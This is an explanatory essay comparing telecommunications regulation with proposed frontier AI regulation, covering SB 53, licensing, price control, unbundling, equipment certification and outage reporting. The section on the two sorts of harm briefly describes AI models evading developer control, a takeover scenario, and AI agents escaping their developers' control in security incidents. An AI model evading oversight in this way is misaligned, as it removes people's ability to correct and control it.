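# Regulating frontier AI and regulating telecommunications: whether catastrophic risk calls for a different kind of regulator

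## The two kinds of regulation and the choice between them

Telecommunications regulation governs telephone, broadcasting and internet networks. Legislatures created it to restrain monopolies, make rival networks connect and share out the radio spectrum. Frontier AI regulation is far newer. It covers the few most advanced AI models at any time and aims mainly to prevent irreversible disasters, such as an epidemic from a pathogen that a model helped to design. California enacted a statute on such models in September 2025, but Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Many current proposals would require a check before a model is released. People on several sides of the debate look to telecommunications for precedents, but they disagree about whether the danger from AI calls for a different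 kind of regulator or the familiar kind with some new powers.

### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer legal questions and summarise research, whereas older software did one job. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on frontier models.

That description is too loose for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. Legislators therefore often set a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together have yearly revenue above $500 million, it is a "large" frontier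 developer and has heavier duties.

The count of operations is a stand-in for danger. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this definition was not precise enough for a regulator and suggested computing power as a first way to pick out candidates. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation during use. SB 53 counts the refinement but not the computation during use, so two models with the same count may differ a good deal in ability.

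Few companies can afford to develop a leading AI system from scratch. The same report puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. As a rough guide to the size of the field, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve.

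A model goes through several stages, and a law can apply at any of them. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then adjust the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, and alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Next they add software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and deploy the whole system. They continue to update it after deployment, and in practice the stages overlap.

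Companies can use an AI system without releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, above all for AI research, and that some might never be released. Their evidence was thin, as they admitted, because companies disclose little about internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) described internal use as a growing practice with limited outside oversight. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that its developer has used only internally, even for months of coding, is not yet deployed. The statute covers internal use separately by requiring large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from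 such use, by default every three months.

There are also two ways to release a model. A company can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers use it over the internet, which allows the company to alter or withdraw it later. Or it can publish the trained parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run and nobody can recall.

### Acting before harm and acting after it

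An advance control is a legal duty or check that applies before harm occurs. SB 53 contains a mild one, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. A pre-deployment control has stricter timing because the developer must satisfy it before releasing the model or putting it to use. Regulation after harm works through courts and enforcement agencies, as when an injured customer sues a manufacturer or a prosecutor charges a fraudster.

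Lawyers call the two approaches *ex ante* and *ex post*, but the terms can mislead. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary on the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, recommends "ex ante" rules to open AI markets and places safety evaluation and auditing under "ex post" governance, because they would follow the opening of the market. The terms more usually mean before and after the harm occurs, so a safety test before release is *ex ante*.

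A law passed after harm has occurred can still prevent further harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) lists American regulation that came after the damage. The Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969, though physicians had identified black lung in the mid-nineteenth century. Yet a limit on coal dust protects miners who are not ill. Whether to legislate before the first AI disaster is therefore a separate question from whether the law should apply before each release, whenever it is passed.

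A licence is legal permission required to carry out an activity, and it is among the strictest advance controls. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed licensing for AI. Under her plan, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and developers would need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The plan is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

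Under a general authorisation, a firm may start operating once it meets published conditions. It sometimes has to notify the regulator first, but it does not need individual approval. Companies that offer internet access in the European Union generally enter the market this way.

In telecommunications, independent commissions have often run such systems. A legislature sets up a commission by statute, usually with several members on fixed terms, to give it some independence from the government of the day. In the United States, this is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which carried out the 1996 Act through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, according to the Brookings commentary.

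### Two sorts of harm

Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, which several statutes and bills define with numbers. SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. For example, a model might coach an amateur through making and releasing a pathogen. The Straits Times reported that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 uses the same two figures.

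Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The most common example is an AI system that takes over critical functions and that nobody can ever bring back under control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. Since then, AI agents, which act with little supervision, have escaped their developers' control in several security incidents, though the loss of control was nowhere near permanent in any of them.

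Existential risks are far larger than catastrophic ones. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. An argument that depends on a loss being final therefore does not necessarily apply to everything a statute calls catastrophic.

Telecommunications regulators deal with different harms. A company without rivals may charge too much, two transmitters on the same frequency may interfere with each other, or a network may shut out its competitors. In the early days of the American telephone, for example, subscribers to one system could not call subscribers to a rival system. Such harms recur, engineers and accountants can measure them, and regulators can often fix them. Customers who switched telephone companies used to risk losing their numbers, which discouraged them from switching even for a better offer. The 1996 Act required local companies to let customers keep their numbers, a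 rule known as number portability. Jonathan Nuechterlein, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, called it a clear success at an October 2026 panel, according to *Should Network-Sharing Rules Reach Big Tech?* (Saxena, 2026).

Such a regulator can use prices as evidence. At the same panel Gigi Sohn, a former counsellor to an FCC chairman, compared average household bills of $81.16 a month in the United States with $31.43 in England, and blamed the American figure on the end of rules that made companies share their networks. She may be wrong about the cause, since the two countries differ in many other ways. But the regulator has these figures and will have next year's too, and it can change a rule that was a mistake.

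The feared harms from frontier AI are rare, very large and perhaps irreversible. There are too few past cases to estimate how often they occur, so the evidence for some of them comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. If the worst of them happened, regulators might have no chance to correct their rules afterwards.

This contrast is less clear than it sounds. Telecommunications harms have sometimes been hard to correct. An antitrust case broke up AT&T, the old telephone monopoly, in the 1980s, but according to Brookings the company has in key respects put itself back together. AI, meanwhile, already does plenty of frequent, measurable harm. Criminals use it in cyberattacks, and it produces faulty code and false information.

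### Why people compare the two industries

A telephone network is expensive to build but cheap to extend to one more caller. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could, and for much of the twentieth century governments treated telephone service as one. Frontier AI has some of the same features. It has high fixed costs and few large firms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life.

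The Brookings commentary extends the parallel. In telephony the chokepoint was the "last mile", the physical line to the customer. AI has a stack of layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications, and a company that controls one layer can shut rivals out of the next. The analogy may be weaker at the model layer because, according to the same commentary, models are starting to become commodities as competition and open models reduce profit margins. Developers can also use distillation to train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one, though this requires a strong model to copy from and so cannot advance the frontier on its own.

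The rest of the comparison comes from political history. On 1 July 1997, President Clinton's *Message to Internet Users on Electronic Commerce* announced *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which asked governments to avoid unnecessary rules and let private business lead. In a September 2025 opinion article, *Will AI's Future be American?*, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the light touch of that period "a playbook that works" and credited it with decades of American dominance in technology. He has also contrasted it with what he regards as Europe's heavy-handed approach, in remarks recorded in the committee's *We Must Do Both*. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* says the legislative framework that the White House issued in 2026 echoes the same policy.

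People who invoke the 1990s mean different policies. Cruz means Washington's largely hands-off treatment of internet services. The Brookings commentary refers to the 1996 Act, under which the FCC required established telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. The two policies were connected because early internet providers reached their customers over ordinary telephone lines. Sohn, in Saxena's report, credited the open-network rules with supporting roughly 7,000 dial-up providers. Nuechterlein disputed the role of the duty to lease out parts of the network and credited the telephone companies' older obligations as common carriers, businesses that must serve all lawful customers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination. On either account, the lightly regulated internet grew on top of a firmly regulated telephone system. The 1997 framework dealt with commerce and the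 1996 Act chiefly with competition, so neither was mainly concerned with catastrophe.

### What a legislator has to settle

A legislator starts with the harm to be prevented, because different harms point towards different tools from telecommunications regulation. SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, while the Brookings commentary puts market power first. Jayapal's framework addresses both, with safety tests for high-risk systems and a ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems.

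There is also disagreement about when to regulate AI. Cruz holds that existing criminal, tort, contract and consumer protection law already governs it. The Los Angeles Times column recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked for a "lighter touch", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for binding regulation like that of cars, aircraft and drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose rules that fail or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

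If some advance control is worth having, policymakers must choose its form and timing. Anderljung and colleagues described a range of options, from safety standards and voluntary certification, through registration and reporting to a regulator, to powers to punish and licences for release or even development. Controls could apply before training, before internal use or before release, though a check at release would not cover a company's earlier internal use of the model.

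Proposals also differ on which institution should regulate AI. The White House framework advises against creating a new federal agency for AI and would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency because they think the accumulated laws written for other industries are a poor foundation. Whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI is also unsettled. Anthropic's draft would override (pre-empt) certain state laws, including California's.

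Advance control may slow useful work or burden small firms more than large ones. It may also invite regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The Los Angeles Times column warns that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it, whereas Cruz warns that only Big Tech, with its lawyers and lobbyists, could find its way through a patchwork of heavy rules. The current proposals include some checks on regulators and licensed companies. Jayapal's charters would need fresh approval every ten years, and under Anthropic's draft the government could block a model only with a judge's consent.

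## How telecommunications regulators work, tool by tool

Most of the American tools come from two statutes. The Communications Act of 1934 set up the FCC with the aim of fast nationwide service, available to everyone as far as possible, at reasonable charges. It also listed the safety of life and property among its purposes. Title II covers common carriers such as telephone companies, and Title III covers radio. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 amended the 1934 Act to open local telephone service to competitors throughout the country. The European Union wrote its framework in 2002, after its member states had ended their legal telephone monopolies, and recast it in 2018 as the European Electronic Communications Code.

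### Common carriage

A customer who can reach only one carrier has no alternative if it refuses service or charges a neighbour less. Courts began to impose duties on carriers of goods late in the Middle Ages, according to *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* by Mark Jamison, who works at the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center and wants to abolish the FCC. The early cases were about refusals and unfair price differences, and nobody seems to have disputed the general level of prices.

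The 1934 Act applied the same idea to telephones. Title II, as now codified, requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to keep its charges and practices just and reasonable. It also bans unjust discrimination between customers who buy a "like" service. A carrier may therefore charge less at night, or set a separate rate for the press, but it needs a good reason to charge two newspapers different rates for the same night-time service. A customer who thinks a carrier has broken these rules can complain to the FCC or sue.

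The duty covers only services that the law classes as common carriage, and changes in technology keep making that class harder to define. By 1980 telephone companies could combine computing services with their lines, so the FCC separated "basic" services, which were common carriage, from "enhanced" ones, which were not. Jamison reports that regulators struggled for years to maintain that distinction. They have had the same trouble with internet access, which the FCC has moved in and out of common carriage as administrations changed.

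Equal treatment also does little for customers if the carrier overcharges all of them. For that, the regulator has to control the price itself.

### Price control

Under the 1934 Act, price control starts when a carrier files a public schedule of its charges, known as a tariff. The carrier normally has to give 120 days' notice of a change, according to the U.S. Code. The FCC can hold a hearing on the new charge and suspend it for up to five months, and the carrier has to prove that the charge is just and reasonable. If the FCC has not decided by the end of the suspension, the charge takes effect, but the FCC can make the carrier record what it collects and later refund any excess with interest. A late decision does limited damage because customers lose only money, which the carrier can repay.

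To judge whether a charge was reasonable, the FCC and the states long used rate-of-return control, which they also applied to other utilities such as electricity and water. The regulator adds up the company's operating costs and allows it a fair return on the capital it has invested:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × capital)

Suppose a telephone company has operating costs of $400 million, including depreciation, and $1 billion of capital. If the regulator allows a 10% return, the company may collect $400 million + $100 million = $500 million a year. With a million lines, that comes to $500 per line.

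Problems arise when the allowed return differs from the actual cost of capital. Suppose investors would accept 8%. If the company builds $100 million of plant that nobody needs, its allowed revenue rises by $10 million a year, while the capital costs it $8 million. The company earns a surplus of $2 million a year on useless equipment, and customers pay the whole $10 million. Economists call this incentive to overbuild the Averch-Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962. Empirical tests, mostly on electricity companies, have given mixed results, so the incentive is better established than its effect on what companies actually built. If capital instead costs 12%, each $100 million of plant loses the company $2 million a year, and it will put off investment that customers need.

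Regulators can defend against this by leaving out of the calculation any plant that was imprudent or is not in use, but they then have to second-guess engineers who know the network far better than they do. They also have to divide costs among services. The same local line carries calls within a state, which the state regulates, and calls between states, which the FCC regulates, so its cost has to be split. Jamison describes the split as a series of political compromises, which the FCC and the states eventually stopped updating.

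Rate-of-return control also gives a company little reason to cut costs. If the company cuts its operating costs by $20 million, the regulator will lower its allowed revenue by the same amount at the next review.

The price cap was meant to fix this. Stephen Littlechild, a British economist, set it out in 1983 for British Telecom, which the government was about to privatise. The regulator lets prices change each year by the rate of inflation minus X, a figure for the efficiency gains it expects, and leaves the formula alone for several years. With inflation at 3% and X at 5%, prices must fall by 2% a year. If the company in the example sells the same amount each year, its revenue drops from $500 million to $490 million after one year and to about $452 million after five. Its own spending no longer affects what it may charge, so its incentives change:

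| What the company does | Effect on yearly profit under rate-of-return control | Effect on yearly profit under a price cap, until the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Builds $100 million of needless plant (capital costs 8%, allowed return 10%) | $2 million more | $8 million less |
| Cuts operating costs by $20 million a year | No change once the regulator resets prices | $20 million more |

A company under a price cap can cut costs by letting service get worse, so regulators usually have to add quality standards. They also have to set X by forecasting how much the company can save. British Telecom's first X was 3, and by 1993 the regulator had raised it to 7.5 because the company kept finding more savings than expected. At each reset the regulator reviews the company's costs and profits, which brings back much of rate-of-return control. A company that expects this has less reason to save money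 shortly before a review.

In 1996 Congress gave the FCC the power, called forbearance, to stop applying rules that are no longer needed. The FCC has used it to end tariff filing for many services.

### Interconnection and unbundling

Suppose a new telephone company signs up 10,000 subscribers in a city with a million lines. If the established company refuses to connect with it, those subscribers can call only about 1% of the city's lines, and few other people will want to sign up. The established company can so keep out a better and cheaper rival without lowering its prices.

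The 1996 Act addressed this with three increasing levels of duties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* section. Every telecommunications carrier must connect with other carriers, directly or through a third network. Local telephone companies must also let others resell their services, give competitors access to their poles and ducts, and arrange payment for completing each other's calls. The heaviest duties fall on incumbents, the local companies already operating when the Act passed. An incumbent must connect with a rival at any technically feasible point, and the connection must be at least as good as the one it gives itself. It must sell its retail services to rivals at wholesale rates and, where there is room, let them install equipment in its buildings. It must also lease parts of its network separately, such as the line to a customer's home, which is known as unbundling.

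The companies negotiate first, and a state commission arbitrates if they cannot agree. Congress gave the FCC six months to write the detailed rules, including the list of parts that incumbents had to lease. For each part, the FCC had to consider whether a rival's ability to offer its service would be impaired without it. A rural company was exempt until a rival made a genuine request and the state commission found the request feasible and not unduly burdensome. The commission had 120 days to decide.

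Unbundling depends on the wholesale price, which the regulator has to set without a market price to copy. Say a line costs the incumbent $20 a month to provide and customers pay $30 for service. If the regulator sets the lease at $12, the incumbent loses $8 on every line and no rival has a reason to build its own. At $28, a rival has $2 left to cover everything else. Deciding which parts of the network incumbents had to lease caused as much trouble as setting the price. The Supreme Court rejected the FCC's reading of the impairment test in 1999, and a federal appeals court struck down much of the FCC's later unbundling rules in 2002 and 2004.

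Jamison concludes that regulated competition proved unworkable. He cites studies finding that competitors appeared mainly in cities, that the regulated prices discouraged entry and that the proceedings were slow and expensive. Supporters of network sharing, such as Gigi Sohn, blame the failure on the retreat from the rules. Both sides could be partly right, since a rule can help entrants while it is in force but cost too much in litigation to last. Brookings adds that the Act changed the FCC's job from supervising secure monopolies to refereeing disputes between competing companies, which brought the agency a good deal of new work.

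EU rules include a way to withdraw such duties. A national regulator first defines a market and asks whether any company has "significant market power" there, roughly the ability to act without much regard for competitors and customers. It can impose duties such as network access or price control only on a company that has this power, and it must repeat the analysis periodically to see whether the duties are still justified. The European Commission lists the markets it expects national regulators to examine, and the number fell from 18 in 2003 to two in 2020.

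### Universal service

Some customers cost far more to serve than they will pay. If a line to a remote farm costs $150 a month and the farmer can afford only $40, a company in a competitive market will not build it.

For most of the twentieth century, American regulators dealt with this through hidden subsidies. They let the telephone monopoly charge some customers more than their service cost, especially for long-distance calls, and used the surplus to keep other bills low. This works only while the overcharged customers have no other provider. Jamison recounts that after the government broke up AT&T in 1984, large customers and long-distance companies began to bypass the local monopolies, which then lost the revenue that had funded the subsidies.

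The 1996 Act replaced the hidden transfers with an open fund. Telephone companies contribute a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and they usually pass the charge on to their customers. The fund supports rural networks, discounts for people on low incomes, internet connections for schools and libraries, and rural health care. EU countries can instead pay for universal service out of general taxation or by sharing the cost among operators.

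The American levy is under strain because the revenue it applies to keeps shrinking. If the fund needs $8 billion and companies report $40 billion of eligible revenue, the levy is 20%. If people switch to messaging and broadband, which do not contribute, and eligible revenue falls to $25 billion, the levy rises to 32%. The actual levy has followed a similar path, from below 6% in 2000 to above 35% in 2025. The remaining telephone customers therefore pay more and more for a fund that now spends much of its money on internet access.

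### Permission to enter the market

The older telephone monopolies depended on licences. An American telephone company needed a franchise or certificate from a city or state, which set the territory it could serve. In return for protection from competitors, the company agreed to serve everyone in the territory at controlled prices. This bargain paid for universal service, and an authority that wanted to keep the bargain had to refuse licences to most newcomers.

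European countries ended their telecommunications monopolies in the 1990s but kept some licensing requirements. Under EU rules of 1997, a member state could require an individual licence from a company that wanted to run a public network or offer a public telephone service. A decision usually took up to six weeks, and in some cases up to four months. A company that wanted to operate in ten countries might need ten licences, with different conditions and fees.

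The Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced most of these licences with general authorisation, and member states had to apply it from July 2003. A country can ask a company to notify it, but cannot make the company wait for a decision. The directive also limited the conditions countries could impose to a fixed list, which included consumer protection, network security, interconnection and contributions to universal service. If a company breaks a condition, the regulator can order it to comply, fine it and, for serious or repeated breaches, bar it from the market. The 2018 Code kept this system.

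The change made sense because, with competition, regulators no longer had a monopoly to protect by limiting the number of companies, which had been the main reason for individual approval. If a new company performs badly, its customers can usually leave, and the regulator can still punish it. But the regulator knows less about a company when it starts and has to rely on later inspections and penalties, which may not reach a small company that disappears with its customers' deposits.

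American law has moved the same way. The 1934 Act required a carrier to get a certificate from the FCC before it built or extended a line, but since 1999 the FCC has given blanket permission for domestic service. International service still needs individual authorisation, which the FCC can revoke on national-security grounds. In Europe and the United States, companies still need individual permission to use many radio frequencies, because they cannot always share a frequency.

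### Spectrum licensing

If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, listeners may hear neither. Each operator bears only part of the harm, so they have little reason to limit their transmissions. At sea, interference could lead to deaths. Congress passed its first radio licensing law in 1912, after the sinking of the *Titanic*. Jamison thinks unclear rules for ship radio may have made that disaster worse.

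That law gave the government little power to turn applicants away. In 1926 a court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not hold a station to its assigned frequency, and stations began to change frequencies and raise their power as they liked. The Radio Act of 1927 therefore set up a commission that could refuse a licence, and the FCC inherited its powers in 1934. Under Title III of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody may transmit by radio without a federal licence. A licence lasts for a limited period and does not give its holder ownership of the channel.

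The FCC first reserves a band of frequencies for a use, such as television or mobile telephones. It then sets technical limits, including the power and location of transmitters, and chooses who may transmit. For decades it chose by comparing applicants at hearings, and in the 1980s it gave out many mobile licences by lottery. Since 1994 it has auctioned most commercial licences, an idea the economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1959.

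An auction is quicker than a hearing and tends to award the licence to the company that values it most, but it can go wrong too. In 1996 NextWave won mobile licences with bids of about $4.7 billion, to be paid in instalments, and then went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take the licences back, and the frequencies went largely unused until after the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2003.

A regulator may reserve too little spectrum for a new use. AT&T's Bell Labs developed the idea of the cellular telephone in 1947 and asked for a large block of frequencies. According to Jamison, the FCC allowed only enough for 23 simultaneous conversations in an area, and it did not authorise commercial cellular service until 1982. He blames the regulator for the delay. Some of it was surely technical, since Motorola did not produce the first modern portable handset until 1973, but the FCC took another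 nine years after that to authorise service. Licensing also gives officials influence over what broadcasters say, because the law requires them to judge stations by the "public interest".

Some transmitters do not need their own licence. Wi-Fi routers, for example, use bands that the FCC opened to unlicensed devices in 1985. The FCC does not approve the people who use these devices. To prevent interference, it requires makers to keep the devices within strict limits on power and frequency, and the devices are checked before they are sold.

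### Testing and certifying equipment

To find a faulty transmitter, an engineer has to drive around with an antenna and take bearings on the signal. That is tolerable for one pirate station, but a design fault in a product that has sold a million copies creates a million possible sources in private homes, and their owners have done nothing wrong. Testing one sample before the first sale is much cheaper. Until 1968, however, the FCC had power over people who used such devices but not over the companies that made them. In *Public Law 90-379* (1968), Congress extended the FCC's power to cover the manufacture, import and sale of these devices.

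The rules cover more than interference. The FCC's *Approval Guide* lists limits on human exposure to radio energy and requirements that mobile phones work with hearing aids. A company must meet the rules before it imports or markets a device, and it follows one of two procedures depending on the risk.

For many lower-risk products, such as computer monitors, the company can approve its own device through a supplier's declaration of conformity. It tests the device, keeps the records and provides a compliance statement with the device. It does not have to use an accredited laboratory, and it need not send the FCC anything unless asked. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) created this procedure by merging two older forms of self-approval, one of which had required an accredited laboratory.

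Devices more likely to cause interference, such as mobile phones and Wi-Fi routers, need certification, which the FCC calls its most rigorous procedure. The maker registers with the FCC and has a sample tested at an accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises. It then sends the results, with photographs, circuit diagrams and a description of how the device works, to a private company called a Telecommunication Certification Body. The certifier checks this file against the rules and, if satisfied, uploads it to an FCC database and grants certification. The maker can then label and sell the product. The certification covers every later unit identical to the sample, apart from ordinary manufacturing variation. Some design changes need further approval.

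Private certifiers got this role in stages. The 1996 Act allowed the FCC to use private organisations for testing and certification. In 2011 manufacturers could still apply to either a private certifier or the FCC, according to Via Satellite's *Equipment Authorizations* (2011). Now every application goes to a private certifier.

The FCC has kept much of the control over equipment approval under the rules in *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, published on eCFR, the federal government's online text of the rules. A certifier cannot waive a rule, punish anyone or hand its decision to a subcontractor. It needs the FCC's agreement before it approves products involving certain kinds of equipment and tests, which the FCC names on a published list. The FCC or the certifier can set aside a faulty grant within 30 days, after which the FCC has to use a revocation procedure. Certifiers must also test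 some of the products they have already approved and report any failures to the FCC. Makers of radios whose software controls the signal have to prevent users from loading unapproved software, since an update could otherwise make a compliant device non-compliant.

Manufacturers pay for the checks, and this is the weak point. Laboratories and certifiers compete for their business, and a lenient or quick one may attract more of it. In June 2026 the FCC moved to withdraw recognition from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. The laboratory had admitted to submitting many reports with data copied from other reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026). FCC staff found 33 device registrations that had apparently relied on identical test reports, even for entirely different products. A certifier that reads each file separately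 could easily miss this, because a copied report may look valid.

The FCC has also begun to worry about who owns the laboratories and where they are. In November 2026 it withdrew recognition from a Shenzhen laboratory because a Chinese state-owned company held 15% of it, above the 10% limit (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). The laboratory replied that its majority owner, the Swiss group SGS, ran its operations. The FCC acted on the ownership figure and did not have to show that any test was wrong.

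In October 2026 the same concern led the FCC to issue a broader order, under which it will recognise only laboratories and certifiers in the United States and in places that have reciprocal agreements with it. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that China, where 82.3% of the testing takes place, is not one of those places. Manufacturers have until December 2028 to find other laboratories, though capacity may shrink sooner if Chinese laboratories do not renew their recognition. Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing* (2026) explains that devices certified before the deadline will not need retesting. That saves manufacturers a lot of money, but a device certified on the basis of a bad test will stay certified unless somebody finds the problem.

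The EU relies more on self-declaration. A manufacturer that follows the official European standards can usually declare its own radio equipment compliant and put the CE mark on it. It needs an outside body to assess the equipment mainly when the standards do not cover the product or it does not follow them. Both systems require more proof before sale for riskier equipment, and later checks on products already on the market catch some of the problems that the first test missed.

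### Outage reporting

When telephones stop working, customers rarely know why. The company knows or soon finds out, but it has good reason not to disclose an embarrassing cause, even though other companies may be running the same faulty software. After a series of large telephone failures in 1991, the FCC began requiring wireline companies to report outages, and in 2004 it extended the requirement to mobile, cable and satellite companies.

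Under the main threshold, a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes). A half-hour outage that affects 30,000 users just meets this threshold. Telephone companies generally have two hours from discovering the outage to notify the FCC, three days to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final report explaining the cause. EU cybersecurity law now sets a similar sequence for significant incidents, with a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

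In April 2014 a software counter at an emergency-call centre in Colorado reached a preset limit and stopped assigning numbers to new calls. More than 6,000 calls to 911 failed across seven states. FCC staff traced the failure to the counter and published the cause so that other operators could check their own systems for similar limits.

A threshold like this misses shorter outages in small places. In a town with 2,000 telephone users, an outage has to last seven and a half hours to reach 900,000 user-minutes and become reportable, unless a special rule applies, such as those for emergency calls. The FCC keeps the reports confidential, partly because they would show an attacker where a network is weak. This lets companies report more frankly, but it also means customers cannot use the reports to compare how reliable networks are.

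## Which telecommunications tools fit frontier AI

Legislators designed most of these tools for companies with market power, which can overcharge customers or shut out rivals without losing much business. Market power is a separate problem from danger, since a company could overcharge for a perfectly safe model, and a laboratory with no customers could train a model that helps someone design a pathogen. A tool that suits the AI industry may therefore do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

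| Tool | Problem in telecommunications | Does frontier AI have this problem? | Does the tool touch catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | A carrier refuses some customers or treats them worse than others | Sometimes, though most customers can turn to another model | Yes, but it may force a company to supply a dangerous capability |
| Price control | A monopoly overcharges | Doubtful for models, more plausible for chips and cloud computing | No, and a cap could encourage cuts in safety spending |
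| Interconnection and unbundling | A newcomer cannot reach the incumbent's subscribers or copy its network | Partly: users of different models need no connection, but models are very expensive to build | Forced sharing of models or training methods could spread dangerous capabilities |
| Universal service | Some customers cost more to serve than they can pay | Partly: small organisations may be unable to afford the best cyber defences | A little, if the subsidy pays for defence |
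| Permission to enter the market | A monopoly needs protection in return for serving everyone | No | Only if the conditions of entry concern safety |
| Spectrum licensing | Transmitters interfere with one another | No | No, so a safety licence needs a different justification |
| Equipment certification | One design fault recurs in every unit sold | Yes | Yes |
| Outage reporting | A company knows why its system failed and others do not | Yes | Yes, if it covers near misses |

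### The case for opening the market

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, wrote the Brookings commentary on the 1996 Act and drew a two-step plan from it. First, the owners of essential inputs would have to offer them on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. He counts computing power, models and distribution among these inputs, and distribution includes the default settings and product bundles that steer people towards one company's AI. Regulators would then deal with the effects of AI through safety evaluation, audits, consumer protection and antitrust cases. An independent expert agency would oversee both steps.

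Wheeler thinks the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see, test or access. This is the weakest part of his plan, because auditors and competitors need different kinds of access. The maker of a Wi-Fi router gives its circuit diagrams to a certifier without opening its business to rivals, and a safety regulator could test a model that stayed closed to everyone else. The order also matters if a disaster could come early, since the fights over access after 1996 lasted years. Wheeler can accept the delay because he worries less about what models do than about companies that block other people's applications.

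*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), looks for market power at each layer of AI supply. It puts Nvidia's share of the main type of AI chip at 80% to 95%. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. The figures are a few years old, but factories and data centres take a long time to build, so these layers change more slowly than models do.

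They consider structural separation the easiest remedy to enforce. It would bar a cloud company from also selling AI models. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. A regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business. Discrimination is harder to catch because a company can hide it in small delays, and its customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

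Narechania and Sitaraman would not leave the matter to antitrust law, because cases take years and the Supreme Court has narrowed the grounds for winning them. A company that sues a rival for pricing below cost must show that the rival could later recover its losses. In a case about AT&T's internet lines, the Court held that a company with no duty to sell wholesale to its competitors also has no duty to set prices that leave them a workable margin. A rule made in advance could cover conduct that antitrust law allows.

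A narrower proposal covers only models. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, drafted a statute based on the 1934 Act's ban on unjust discrimination. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant.

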